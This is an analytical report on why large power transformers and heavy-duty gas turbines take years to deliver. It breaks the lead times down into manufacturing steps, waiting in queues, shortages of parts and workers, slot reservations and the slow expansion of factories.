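A utility first decides which manufacturers may bid by auditing their factories, quality control and certificates. This can take several years for a new supplier, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The utility then sends a specification to the approved firms, and each works out a design and a price. The tender takes perhaps two to six months.

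The winner designs the unit in full. Spending more on copper and steel reduces the electricity the transformer will waste over its life, so the designers look for the lowest combined cost of materials and wasted electricity. The transformer also has to fit the factory's cranes and the route to the site. The customer then checks the drawings and often asks for changes. Two to four months is a reasonable estimate for design and approval together.

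Manufacturers go through this design stage for almost every order. The department's 2014 report gave an average of about 1.3 transformers per design, and *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) gives the same number. At that ratio, about three in four units are the first built to their design. A buyer who accepted an existing design could skip most of this stage. Much of the time is taken up by correspondence, so even a buyer who needed a new design would save weeks by answering the manufacturer's questions within the hour.

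### Winding and assembly

In the training talk *Reliable Manufacturing Process*, Vir (2024), head of engineering at the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha, puts the production cycle at 20 to 80 days. If these are working days, the upper end is 16 weeks. The Department of Energy says manufacture takes more than six months, but it probably includes design and the purchase of materials, while Vir counts only time on the factory floor.

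Manufacturers rarely publish times for single steps, so the figures below are rough estimates for a unit of about 300 MVA. Any of them could be off by half.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Specification and tender | 2–6 months |
| Design and approval | 2–4 months |
| Core cutting and stacking | 1–2 weeks, alongside winding |
| Coil winding | 3–6 weeks |
| Assembly of core, coils and connections | 2–3 weeks |
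| Drying | 2–4 days with vapour, a week or more with hot air |
| Tanking and oil filling | 3–6 days |
| Resting | 1–4 days |
| High-voltage and other tests | 1–2 weeks |
| Dismantling | 3–7 days |
| Transport | 1–2 weeks overland, 1–2 months from overseas |
| Site assembly, oil filling and checks | 2–5 weeks |

With vapour drying, these steps add up to 7 to 13 weeks from the start of winding to the end of the tests, which is in the upper part of Vir's range. The lower part covers smaller and simpler units.

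The core is seldom the slow part of building a transformer. Machines cut steel sheet about 0.3 millimetres thick into strips, and workers stack them with staggered joints so that the magnetic field passes easily from one strip to the next. A core leg a metre thick contains more than 3,000 layers. Rough edges or gaps between the strips would waste energy and make noise.

Winding takes longer because people do most of it by hand. A winder guides paper-covered copper onto a turning cylinder, keeps it tight, inserts spacers that leave channels for the oil, and swaps the positions of parallel conductors at set points so that they share the current evenly. Only one or two people can work on a coil at a time. But a three-phase transformer with high-voltage, low-voltage and auxiliary windings needs nine coils, and separate machines can wind them in parallel. If each coil takes two weeks, winding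 all nine takes six weeks on three machines or two weeks on nine.

Workers then press the coils to their exact height, lower them onto the core legs, close the top of the core and connect the leads. They check the voltage ratio between the windings before the assembly goes into the oven, because any mistake they find later means drying the whole assembly again.

### Drying

Paper and pressboard consist mainly of cellulose, which is made of long chains of sugar units. Each unit has three oxygen-hydrogen groups that attract water, so the fibres absorb water from the air until the two are in balance. Steeves, in *Vapor phase transformer drying*, puts the water content at about 5% by weight when the material reaches the factory, and somewhat more after it has lain in humid air. Virginia Transformer, a US manufacturer, gives 8–10% in *Manufacturing*, a description of its own process. Water makes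 the insulation age faster and lowers the voltage it can withstand, so manufacturers aim for less than 0.5%, and for some voltage classes as little as 0.1%.

A large unit might contain ten tonnes of cellulose. Drying it from 5% to 0.5% moisture means removing about 450 litres of water, which has to travel through the solid material to a surface.

Drying time rises with the square of the insulation's thickness. If a board three millimetres thick dries in six hours, one of twelve millimetres needs about four days at the same temperature. Higher voltages require thicker insulation, so the transformers with the highest voltages take longest to dry. Manufacturers reduce this time by drying thick pieces and single coils separately before assembly, and by building barriers from several thin boards with gaps between them.

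The last traces of water take disproportionately long to remove. In simple diffusion, the remaining water falls by the same fraction in equal intervals, so drying from 5% to 0.1% takes about three-quarters longer than drying from 5% to 0.5%. The real difference is larger, because water moves more slowly through drier cellulose and the last molecules are the most tightly bound. Heat speeds up drying, but much above 130°C the cellulose breaks down too quickly.

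The traditional drying method uses hot air followed by a vacuum. Air carries little heat, so warming more than a hundred tons of steel and copper with it takes days. Steeves points out that the heating must be complete before the vacuum is applied, since hardly any heat reaches the insulation once the air is gone. Evaporation also cools the insulation. Removing 450 litres of water takes enough heat to cool ten tonnes of insulation by nearly 70 degrees, so operators may have to let the air back in and heat again. The whole procedure can take more than a week for a 220-kilovolt unit.

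Kerosene vapour does the same job in perhaps two to four days. Operators at VTC pump most of the oxygen out of the oven and let in solvent vapour, which condenses on the transformer. A kilogram of kerosene vapour gives off roughly 250 kilojoules when it condenses, while a kilogram of air gives off 20 kilojoules when it cools by 20 degrees. The vapour also condenses most where the surface is coldest, so the temperature evens out. Because little oxygen remains, the operators can heat the transformer somewhat more without damaging the paper. Some water leaves during heating. The operators then lower the pressure to less than a thousandth of an atmosphere to draw out the rest, and flood the oven with oil to seal the pores.

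Low-frequency heating warms the windings from the inside. Technicians short-circuit one winding and send a current through the other, which heats the copper and then the paper around it. At around one hertz or less, a low voltage can drive a large current, so technicians can heat the windings under vacuum. The voltage needed at the normal 50 or 60 hertz would be high enough to cause sparks in the vacuum. The method suits small transformers and repairs on site. In a large unit it leaves the core and the outer insulation cool, so technicians usually combine it with hot oil or hot air. VTC sprays hot oil on units that don't fit in its vapour ovens.

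The tank has to be ready before drying ends, because the insulation starts to absorb water again as soon as it is exposed to air. Workers tighten the bolts, lower the assembly into the tank and cover it with oil. They then drain the oil, apply a vacuum again and refill the tank with hot, clean oil.

### Resting and testing

The transformer then stands for one to four days, or longer if it is built for the highest voltages. During this time, oil continues to soak into the pressboard, and small gas bubbles dissolve or rise to the top. Electricity breaks down gas more easily than oil, so testing too early could damage a sound transformer.

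Standards fix the length of several tests. In one, the winding must withstand a high voltage from a separate source for 60 seconds. In another, engineers raise the voltage briefly, then hold it somewhat lower for an hour while they monitor for partial discharges, tiny sparks that reveal a weak spot. The pulses that imitate lightning peak in about a millionth of a second. Preparing and connecting the equipment takes far longer than any of these tests.

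The length of the heating test depends on how quickly the oil warms. Engineers load the transformer until the oil temperature rises by less than one degree an hour, then continue for three hours to confirm that it is steady. If the oil's final temperature is 50 degrees above the surrounding air, and the oil closes about two-thirds of the remaining gap to that temperature every three hours, the test takes between eleven and twelve hours. Manufacturers often skip the test for a repeat of an earlier design, but with 1.3 units per design there are few repeats.

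A failure is expensive because the transformer has to go back several steps. Even for a small repair, workers have to drain the oil, open the tank, dry the insulation again, refill the tank, let the transformer stand and retest it, which takes about a month. Replacing a burnt coil can take two to three months because workers have to wind a new one and take the core apart to fit it. The manufacturer loses a large part of its profit on the unit, and other customers wait longer because the repair takes up winders and test equipment meant for their orders.

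With vapour drying, one to two of the 7 to 13 weeks go to drying, soaking, resting and heating. Much of the rest is skilled manual work, which a factory can shorten by adding shifts and winding more coils at once.

### Getting it to the site

After the tests, workers drain the oil again and remove the radiators and bushings. The transformer may still weigh two to three times the normal railway limit of about 100 tons, so it travels on a Schnabel car, a railway wagon in two halves with the load suspended between them. The Department of Energy counted about 30 of these in North America in 2014 and gave a rental price of up to $2,500 a day. At that rate, two months' rental would cost $150,000, which is little compared with the price of the transformer. The difficulty is finding a free car and a line that can bear the weight.

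Transport and assembly can be quick if the designers plan for them. In a US government exercise in 2012, engineers took three new single-phase 345-kilovolt transformers from St. Louis to Houston by road and had them running within six days. The units were already built and light enough for trucks, and crews had prepared the site. Utilities that lose a transformer normally use a spare, and there is no well-documented case of a manufacturer rushing a new large unit from design to delivery. The best evidence of how fast a factory can build one comes from ordinary years with short queues.

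### How much of the lead time is waiting

In 2010, US manufacturers delivered large power transformers in 5 to 12 months and foreign manufacturers in 6 to 16, according to the Department of Energy. The shortest of these lead times, about 22 weeks, covered everything from order to delivery.

NIAC, the US advisory council, cites average transformer lead times of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. One US factory told the council that new customers would wait five years. According to POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found lead times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which connect power stations to the grid. *Making the Connection* (2025), a joint report by Wood Mackenzie and an industry association, gives 143 weeks for step-up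 units and notes that the 128-week lead time for power transformers was ten weeks shorter than in the previous quarter.

Figures from 2026 are less precise. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lead times of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. According to Power Peak Digest, which summarises Rystad's research, the usual wait in Europe and North America is two to three years, about twice that of 2019, and some large units take three to six. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company president, cites an estimate of up to four years from the consultancy PwC, which is consistent with the other figures.

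The waiting share can be estimated by assuming 12 weeks for design, 12 for the factory and 6 for dismantling and transport. The total of 30 weeks is cautious, since the fastest US deliveries in 2010 took 22 weeks.

| Quoted lead time | Weeks | Left after 30 weeks of work | Waiting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 2021 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Average, 2024 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Power transformers, mid-2025 | 128 | 98 | 77% |
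| Generator step-up units, mid-2025 | 144 | 114 | 79% |
| Upper estimate, 2026 | 208 | 178 | 86% |

The 12 weeks in the factory are only 9% of the 128-week total. They include some waiting, for example when a finished core sits until the last coil is ready, so waiting makes up slightly more of the total than the table shows.

The growth in lead times roughly matches Little's law. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that US supply of power transformers fell 30% short of demand in 2025. At that rate, the backlog grows by 22 weeks of output a year. Between 2021 and 2024, the average lead time grew by about 23 weeks a year. The match is partly luck, since the shortfall was probably different then, and lead times rose much less after 2024 even though the shortfall persisted. Some customers evidently postponed projects or bought elsewhere instead of joining the line. For 2026, Wood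 Mackenzie puts the US shortage at 15%, and Rystad finds that lead times have largely stopped growing.

### Shorter waits in Asia

The 12-month lead times that CWIEME Berlin gives for the Asia-Pacific region probably come from a shorter queue rather than faster work. In 2010 foreign manufacturers needed slightly longer than American ones, partly because of the sea voyage. An Asian factory that quotes 12 months today still has about 22 weeks left after the 30 weeks of work, so orders there wait in a queue too.

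The main difference is spare capacity. Power Peak Digest lists Turkey, China, South Korea and India as having some. Chinese factories probably also benefit from large domestic orders for common designs, which save engineering time and let winders repeat the same coil.

Imports made up an estimated 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, but most utilities have avoided Chinese manufacturers since Washington first restricted Chinese equipment on the high-voltage grid. Data centre operators were less reluctant and used Chinese units to shorten their wait, so Wood Mackenzie expects new restrictions to affect them most. Tariffs also make imports more expensive, and utilities have to go through the long qualification process before ordering from an unfamiliar supplier.

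Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by POWER Magazine, goes further and denies that there is a shortage. He offers standard substation units within 12 to 14 months of the approval of the first drawings and blames longer waits on utilities' lists of approved vendors. Tarver earns a 12–15% commission on such deals, and the magazine notes that his claim is difficult to check. It is plausible for some buyers, but finding room for a few dozen orders a year in half-empty factories doesn't show that those factories could supply everyone. Still, it suggests that part of the American queue comes from rules about whom to buy from, and a buyer free to ignore those rules could avoid that part without any new factories.

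### Parts, people and machines

The waiting time of a typical order includes several smaller waits for materials and parts. A transformer maker has to buy core steel, bushings and often a tap changer, the switch that adjusts the voltage by adding or removing turns of the winding. Few firms make any of these. Core steel mills are running at capacity, according to Dunlop, and NIAC reports that American manufacturers have trouble finding the steel at home and pay more to import it. High-voltage bushings took up to five months to get in 2014, when the Department of Energy described them as a common cause of delay. By 2026 they took two years, according to Patel.

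A two-year wait for bushings may add nothing to the lead time for a customer at the back of the line. If the factory can't start the transformer for two years anyway, it orders the bushings now and they arrive in time. For a customer who goes straight to the front, the bushings become the longest wait.

Adding capacity for parts can be cheap. *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that GE Vernova is spending about $30 million to make more bushings at its plant near Milan, adding some 50 jobs, while a new transformer factory costs hundreds of millions. If missing bushings are delaying finished transformers, money spent on bushings yields far more output than the same money spent on a new factory.

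Workers seem to be the scarcest resource inside the factory. Manufacturers told NIAC that a lack of workers was one of their largest obstacles to expansion. Many plants are in rural areas with few applicants, and winders need long training. Some plants could produce more by adding another shift or weekend work if they had the staff. Higher wages would attract some workers, and experienced winders from other plants could start at once, though their old employers would then produce less.

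Ovens are less likely to cause delays. VTC's plant in Rincon, Georgia, has three large vapour ovens, which can dry more than 200 transformers a year if each takes five days. With hot air and ten days each, the number would be about 110. One test bay, at eight days per transformer, handles only about 45 a year, and a transformer that fails and has to be retested delays those behind it. A factory with one bay and three vapour ovens would therefore gain more from a second bay than from a fourth oven.

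Standard designs would relieve several of these limits at once. One large manufacturer told NIAC that more standardization could raise output at its existing plants by a significant factor. Designers would have less to do, winders would make fewer mistakes on familiar coils, and test engineers could skip some tests. Queues may also shrink quickly when products are simpler. Lead times for small distribution transformers, which serve streets and single buildings, peaked above 100 weeks in 2023 and have since eased, according to CWIEME Berlin. Lower demand explains part of that drop, because many utilities had filled their warehouses with pole-mounted units.

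### New factories

Manufacturers have announced many new plants since 2023. The dates below come from POWER Magazine and Fazal, except for the decision on Charlotte, which NIAC had already mentioned in June 2024.

| Plant | Announced or approved | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, Charlotte, North Carolina | by June 2024 | early 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, South Boston, Virginia | 2025 | by 2028 |
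| GE Vernova, Hai Phong, Vietnam | March 2026 | full operation in 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Karjan, India | June 2026 | completion between April 2027 and March 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Gallman, Mississippi | September 2026 | 2029 |
| Siemens Energy, India | February 2026 | 2030–2032 |

Most of these firms allow two to three years. The Indian projects fall outside that range, with less than two years for Karjan and four to six for Siemens Energy. None of the six has reached its planned opening date, so it is too early to say whether they will be on time. Even after a factory opens, it has to train its winders, and utilities will want to audit it before they order.

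Some announced projects add less capacity than they seem to. Hitachi's $528 million plant in Gallman will have more than double the capacity of its existing factory in nearby Crystal Springs, but it will take over that factory's production, so the net gain is only a little more than the existing factory's capacity. Expanding a plant that stays open can be much cheaper. Virginia Transformer plans to raise output in Georgia by 70% for $40 million.

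Altogether, Rystad expects nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of new capacity worldwide in 2026. Fazal cites a McKinsey estimate that buyers in Europe and North America wanted 914 GVA in 2025, while factories there supplied 566 GVA. The new capacity would cover more than half of that gap if all of it ran at full output and served those two regions. That won't happen immediately, but expansion on this scale is probably one reason lead times have levelled off.

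Given such demand, it may seem odd that manufacturers did not add more capacity sooner. Siemens Energy is spending about 20.6 billion rupees ($230 million) on 30 GVA of capacity in India. At recent European contract prices of $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, a year's output would sell for around a billion dollars. Indian prices may well be lower, and larger units cost less per MVA, but the factory is clearly not expensive relative to the value of its output. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* also found that margins on power transformers had quadrupled.

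Manufacturers that expanded during the US housing boom of 2004–2007 suffered badly after the 2008 financial crisis, and NIAC found them wary of expanding again. A factory lasts for decades, but most American utilities have detailed building plans for only the next few years. European utilities have committed to purchases for five to ten years, which in effect reserves production slots and pushes other customers back. A rich buyer who made similar commitments would get an earlier place in the queue and give the manufacturer a reason to expand, though building the new capacity would still take years.

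### What priority at one factory gains

If a buyer paid a manufacturer to put one order ahead of all others, the 98 weeks of waiting would disappear and the transformer would arrive after 30 weeks instead of 128. With an existing design, quick approvals, nine winding machines and a nearby site, the total could fall to about 13 weeks: two for paperwork, seven in the factory and four for dismantling and transport.

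Both results require the parts to be in stock. If the buyer has to wait two years for new bushings, which the factory needs for the tests, the transformer arrives after about 110 weeks. Priority at the transformer factory alone then saves only 18 of the 128 weeks. To get the full saving, the buyer also needs priority at the bushing maker, and perhaps at the tap changer maker and the steel mill. Alternatively, the buyer could use bushings already in stock for another customer's order, if they fit. Manufacturers usually match bushings to one transformer, so the buyer's engineers might have to change the design to suit the parts.

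Priority also does little for a buyer who needs a hundred transformers. A factory that has one test bay and makes 45 units a year would take more than two years to deliver them, even if it served no other customer. The buyer has to spread the order over many manufacturers, which means more designs and more audits. A buyer who needs only one transformer may get it fastest by paying another utility for one that has just passed its tests, provided the voltages match.

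## A heavy-duty gas turbine

A buyer who ordered a large gas turbine from the American manufacturer GE Vernova in mid-2026 could expect it in 2031, although building one takes less than a year. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. All three publish their backlogs, so outsiders can calculate the length of the queue and compare it with the delivery dates buyers are given.

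A gas turbine works like a jet engine that drives a generator. A compressor squeezes air, burners heat it with natural gas, and the hot gas spins rows of blades on a shaft. *Heavy-duty* turbines are large turbines built for permanent power stations, with outputs from about 60 to more than 500 megawatts. *Aeroderivatives* are adapted aircraft engines. They are smaller and less efficient in the long run, but crews can install them much faster.

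### A queue in the public accounts

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova (2026) had 116 gigawatts (GW) under contract, 53 GW as firm orders and 63 GW as slot reservations. It had shipped 3 GW in the previous three months and planned to ship 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year, from then on. By Little's law, 116 GW is 5.8 years of work at that rate, or 4.8 years at the 24 GW a year planned for 2028. The table follows the company's planned increases year by year, with the 2029 figure interpolated.

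| Period | Planned output | Total since mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| 2027 | 20 GW | 30 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 54 GW |
| 2029 | about 27 GW | 81 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 111 GW |
| 2031 | 30 GW | 141 GW |

On this schedule, the last of the 116 GW ships around the end of February 2031, after four years and eight months. This agrees with the quoted date, since the company was taking reservations for 2031 that July (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

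In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) reported that about 10 GW of its 2029 production was still for sale. It ended the year with 83 GW under contract, according to the transcript of its next results call (MarketBeat, 2026). Over the following six months, that total grew by 33 GW, or about a year and a half of output, and the earliest available production slots moved from 2029 to 2031.

The company signed 52 GW in the first nine months of the year, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of its results. Of that, it signed 41 GW in the first half and so 11 GW in the third quarter. If it shipped the planned 5 GW, it had about 122 GW under contract at the end of September, and a new order would have shipped around July 2031. The company expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, enough to fill almost all of 2031. A buyer who signed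 in December instead of June would therefore get the turbine nearly ten months later.

These dates are averages. The totals include aeroderivatives, which have their own production lines, and some customers choose a late date because their sites won't be ready sooner.

Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 GW of large turbines and Mitsubishi had 35 GW, according to Jaffe (2026), an energy writer for the training company EUCI. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, reports lead times at Siemens Energy of three years or more. If 69 GW takes at least three years to deliver, the company makes at most 23 GW a year. It booked 15 GW in one quarter. If it kept selling at that rate without expanding, its lead time would grow by more than a year and a half every year. The company's total backlog suggests a similar wait. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Siemens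 Energy Revenue Jumps 15.5% to €44.2 Billion, Orders Hit €68.1 Billion*, puts it at €164 billion, or 3.7 years of revenue, though that also covers wind turbines, grid equipment and long service contracts.

If Mitsubishi makes 10 GW a year, which is a guess, its customers would wait three and a half years, and the three firms together would make a little over 50 GW a year. Buyers ordered 38 GW in one quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). A customer who finds one maker fully booked is unlikely to find another with much spare capacity.

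### Building one turbine

Turbine makers don't publish how long each step takes. The last line below comes from GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik. The other figures are rough estimates for a large unit that never waits for a machine or a worker, and any of them could be off by half.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Forging the rotor discs, with heat treatment and testing | 2–4 months |
| Machining the discs | 1–2 months |
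| Casting and finishing a full set of hot blades and vanes | 2–3 months, alongside the discs |
| Stacking the rotor, fitting blades, balancing | 3–5 weeks |
| Assembly in the casing | 4–8 weeks |
| Final checks and packing | 1–3 weeks |
| Transport | 2–8 weeks |
| Installation and start-up on site | up to 18 months |

With all parts at hand, the factory therefore needs 8 to 16 weeks. Starting from raw metal, it takes five to ten months.

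The rotor is usually a stack of thick discs held together by long bolts. Each disc weighs several tonnes and turns 50 or 60 times a second, so a hidden flaw could tear the machine apart. A mill melts the alloy two or three times to remove impurities, presses it into shape, heat-treats it and checks it for flaws with ultrasound. The metal has to warm and cool slowly because the discs are thick. Few presses are large enough for the biggest discs.

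Assembly is mostly careful fitting. Workers slide the blades into slots around each disc, spin the finished rotor and correct its balance, then lower it into the bottom half of the casing and measure the gaps between the blades and the casing. The gaps must be narrow enough to avoid wasting gas but wide enough to keep the blades from rubbing. Makers run new models at full load on test stands for months, but most ordinary units burn fuel for the first time at the customer's site.

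If the work takes eight months and the turbine ships after 56, the order waits for 48 months. That is 86% of the lead time, the same share as for the slowest transformers.

Strazik said that installing a heavy-duty turbine can take another 18 months after it leaves the factory in Greenville, South Carolina, while an aeroderivative may be running after six months. At a large plant, much of that time goes into the boiler and steam turbine that turn the exhaust heat into more electricity. A turbine that ships in 2031 may therefore not produce power until 2032 or 2033. Some customers buy aeroderivatives to supply power until then.

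### Casting a blade

The blades right behind the burners work in gas at around 1,500°C or more, although their metal melts at about 1,350°C. They survive because cooler air flows through channels inside them and out through small holes, and because a ceramic coating keeps some of the heat away. Spinning also puts them under heavy load. At 60 turns a second, each kilogram of blade a metre from the axis pulls outward with the force of a 14-tonne weight.

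Hot metal under such a load slowly stretches, mostly along the boundaries between its crystals. Makers therefore grow the most heavily stressed blades as single crystals, which have no such boundaries. The estimates below are for one blade with no waiting time.

| Step | Estimated time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ceramic core | 4–7 days | slow firing, to avoid cracks |
| Wax pattern | 1–2 days | manual work |
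| Ceramic shell | 5–10 days | drying |
| Melting out the wax, firing the shell | 1 day | heating the shell |
| Casting | ½–1 day | heat leaving the metal |
| Removing the shell and core | 1–3 days | chemistry in narrow channels |
| Heat treatment | 2–4 days | diffusion in the metal |
| Grinding and drilling | 2–4 days | machine time |
| Coating | 3–5 days | several separate treatments |
| Inspections along the way | 2–3 days | skilled staff and X-ray equipment |

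The total is three to six weeks. A foundry can take about a week off by keeping finished cores in stock.

The ceramic core has the shape of the blade's cooling channels. Workers place it in a metal mould and inject wax around it to form a copy of the blade. They fix the copy to a wax base with channels for the molten metal, and check that the core hasn't shifted, because an error of half a millimetre could leave one wall of the blade too thin.

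A robot or a worker then dips the wax into a ceramic slurry, covers it with ceramic sand and lets it dry, perhaps ten times. Each coat takes several hours to dry. Heat would speed up the drying but would also make the wax swell and crack the shell, so foundries rely on moving air and controlled humidity. By the thickness rule, a coat half as thick dries in a quarter of the time, so twice as many coats would dry in half the total time. But the size of the sand grains limits how thin a coat can be, and the finished shell has to hold heavy liquid metal for hours without sagging.

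High-pressure steam melts out the wax in minutes. The foundry then fires the shell, heats it above the metal's melting point in a vacuum furnace, and fills it with molten metal. The bottom of the shell stands on a water-cooled copper plate, where many small crystals start to grow. Only one of them gets through a narrow spiral passage, and it grows into the whole blade as the shell sinks slowly out of the furnace's hot zone.

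The mould moves at a few millimetres a minute at most. A small blade and its base, together 35 centimetres long, take about two hours at 3 millimetres a minute, and a 65-centimetre casting takes about seven hours at 1.5 millimetres a minute. As with a silicon crystal, the speed is limited by how fast heat escapes. If the mould sinks too fast, new crystals form and spoil the blade, and if it sinks too slowly, chains of small stray crystals can appear along the blade's surface. Some furnaces lower the mould into a bath of liquid tin, which removes heat faster than radiation into a vacuum and can roughly double the speed, but the hours saved are a small part of the weeks it takes to make a blade.

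Workers break off the shell, and hot caustic solution under pressure dissolves the core. The solution has to move through channels a few millimetres wide, so large cores can take days to dissolve. An acid bath then makes any stray crystals visible, and X-rays show the crystal's orientation and any leftover pieces of core.

The metal freezes unevenly, growing in tiny branches with some of its elements collecting between them. Heat treatment at around 1,300°C lets the atoms spread out again. The temperature has to rise in steps, because the unevenly mixed regions would otherwise melt. A second, longer stage at lower temperatures forms the fine particles that make the alloy strong. Faster cooling during casting makes the branches finer, so the atoms have a shorter distance to travel and the 1,300°C treatment takes less time.

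Finally, machines grind the foot of the blade to fit its slot and drill the cooling holes with lasers or sparks. Coaters spray on a metal layer that resists corrosion, heat the blade to bond the layer, and add the ceramic. Inspectors blow air through the finished blade to check that the channels are open.

### Why blades hold up whole turbines

GE Vernova's schedule shows that the supply of parts limits its output more than the machines in its factories do. By the end of 2026 it will have installed about 400 new machine tools, enough for most of the increase to 24 GW a year. But it plans to reach 24 GW only in 2028 because, as Strazik explained in December 2025, the supply of parts to be machined will lag behind. In July he said that the castings and forgings for the increase would arrive during 2027.

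Only a handful of foundries in the West can cast large single-crystal blades, and two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, dominate the business. Both also cast blades for aircraft engines, which compete with turbine blades for specialist workers, some of the same furnaces and scarce metals such as rhenium. Engine makers order steadily for decades, for both new aircraft and spare parts, while turbine orders rise and fall steeply, so a foundry with a free furnace has good reason to prefer the engine maker.

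Even when a blade is already approved, a new foundry has to develop and test its own process for casting it. The moulds for the wax and the core take months to make. The foundry then casts trial blades, cuts some of them up, and tests how the metal stretches under load and heat, often for 1,000 hours or more. If the blades crack or contain stray crystals, it changes the process and begins again. Getting from the first mould to regular deliveries probably takes one to three years. The turbine maker has little incentive to hurry, because a bad batch could wreck machines at dozens of power stations.

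Raising the share of good castings is faster than building foundries. If 60% of a foundry's castings pass inspection and better control raises this to 80%, the foundry delivers a third more blades from the same furnaces. A buyer with great computing power could help by offering better computer models of how the metal freezes.

Turbine makers can also sell designs with parts that are easier to make. Half of GE Vernova's increase from 20 to 24 GW comes from an older 90-megawatt model built in Belfort, France. It burns more gas per unit of electricity, but the company has made more than 1,000 and can build more without new investment.

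Overhauls will need blades as well. GE Vernova has about 130 of its most efficient turbines, the HA series, in operation, and 325 including those on order. Each one that runs around the clock needs a major overhaul about every four years, so the company will do about 80 overhauls a year when all 325 are running. If half of a future annual output of 30 GW consists of 400 MW HA turbines, it will build about 40 a year, half as many as it overhauls. Workshops can repair and recoat many used blades, but overhauls will still need large numbers of new ones.

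### How slot reservations work

Most buyers now pay to reserve a turbine before they order one. In the second quarter of 2025, GE Vernova signed contracts for 9 GW, of which 7 GW were reservations, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Customers also turned 3 GW of older reservations into firm orders that quarter.

A reservation gives the customer a production date and, in practice, a price. The customer uses the time to arrange permits, a gas pipeline, a grid connection and a construction company. GE Vernova books a firm order only once it sees a credible schedule for all of these. The company expected enough customers to reach that point in the second half of 2026 for firm orders to overtake reservations.

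The company doesn't publish its reservation fees, but its accounts show an upper limit. In the second quarter of 2026, working capital brought in $6.4 billion, mainly from down payments. Divided by the 20 GW signed, that is $320 million per gigawatt. The fee must be well below this, because the $6.4 billion also includes payments from customers who turned older reservations into orders and from buyers of grid equipment.

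Whether a customer may sell its place depends on the contract. The maker usually wants a say, since it has to match the turbine to the site. A buyer can sometimes get around a ban on transfers by acquiring the company that holds the reservation. GE Vernova has proposed a more flexible arrangement to large data centre companies, in which they would commit to a minimum volume for 2031 to 2035 and decide later where the turbines go and who builds and runs the plants. None had signed when Strazik described the idea in December 2025.

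Selling a place in the queue doesn't increase the number of turbines made. Suppose a utility sells its place for March 2029 to a data centre company. The company gets the one turbine due that month, the utility goes to the back of the queue and gets its own in 2031, and everyone in between keeps their place. If the manufacturer instead put a new buyer's 5 GW order at the front, all its other customers would wait three months longer.

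Selling a place in the turbine queue can benefit both sides. A gigawatt of AI data centre capacity costs tens of billions of dollars, and the turbines to power it cost perhaps one billion. The data centre's owner loses far more from a two-year delay than a utility that can keep an old coal plant running, so the owner can pay the utility enough to make waiting worthwhile. The utility's customers, who are not party to the deal, may face higher bills or dirtier air as a result.

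### Taking a whole year's output

A buyer who outbid everyone else for GE Vernova's turbines from January 2027 would get at most 20 GW that year. Perhaps 10 to 15 GW of that would suit a buyer who wanted to build in one place, because GE Vernova's customers are spread over 26 countries and turbines have to match the local grid. Large turbines turn 50 times a second for Europe and most of Asia and 60 times a second for North America, and the two versions have different parts.

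Very little of this would produce electricity within the year. Heavy-duty turbines shipped in January 2027 would need 18 months of work on site and start in mid-2028. Only the aeroderivatives could start sooner. GE Vernova shipped 16 of them in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the buyer would receive 32 in the first half of 2027 and could have them running by December. At 35 to 50 MW each, they would supply 1.1 to 1.6 GW.

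The buyer could speed things up by preparing the sites before the turbines arrive and by running the turbines without the steam section at first, though this would burn more gas. The fastest way to get large amounts of power would be to buy nearly finished plants from their owners, but those plants are where their owners needed them. Meanwhile, all the other customers would wait a year longer.

### Why makers expand slowly

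Demand for gas turbines has collapsed twice in the last 25 years. In the late 1990s, independent power companies in the United States ordered hundreds of turbines because they expected high electricity prices. New gas-fired capacity there peaked at around 60 GW in 2002. By then the energy trader Enron had gone bankrupt, lenders had become nervous and power prices had fallen. Many buyers cancelled their orders, even though they lost deposits or paid penalties, and some finished turbines spent years in storage.

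The second slump came in the 2010s, as wind and solar power became cheap. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was falling to about 110. Siemens and General Electric cut thousands of jobs, and in 2018 General Electric wrote off about $22 billion in its power business. The foundries lost orders in both slumps, so they too are wary of adding capacity to meet a boom.

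This history helps explain why the makers reacted late. In October 2025 GE Vernova still saw no justification for more than 20 GW a year, according to Utility Dive. In December it announced 24 GW for 2028, and the following July it added a target of 30 GW for 2030. Expanding therefore takes two to four years, even though the company is only adding machines inside its existing buildings. It has also agreed regular weekend shifts with its workers and hired people about a year before it needed them so that they could learn alongside experienced colleagues.

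Customers pay in advance, so money no longer limits expansion. Their down payments cover the entire cost of GE Vernova's expansion. In the first half of 2026 the company generated about $10 billion in free cash flow, after spending $1.4 billion on research and equipment, and returned about $4 billion to shareholders. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy had a free cash flow of €8.8 billion in its last financial year and announced plans to buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares. Both companies could pay for much larger expansions.

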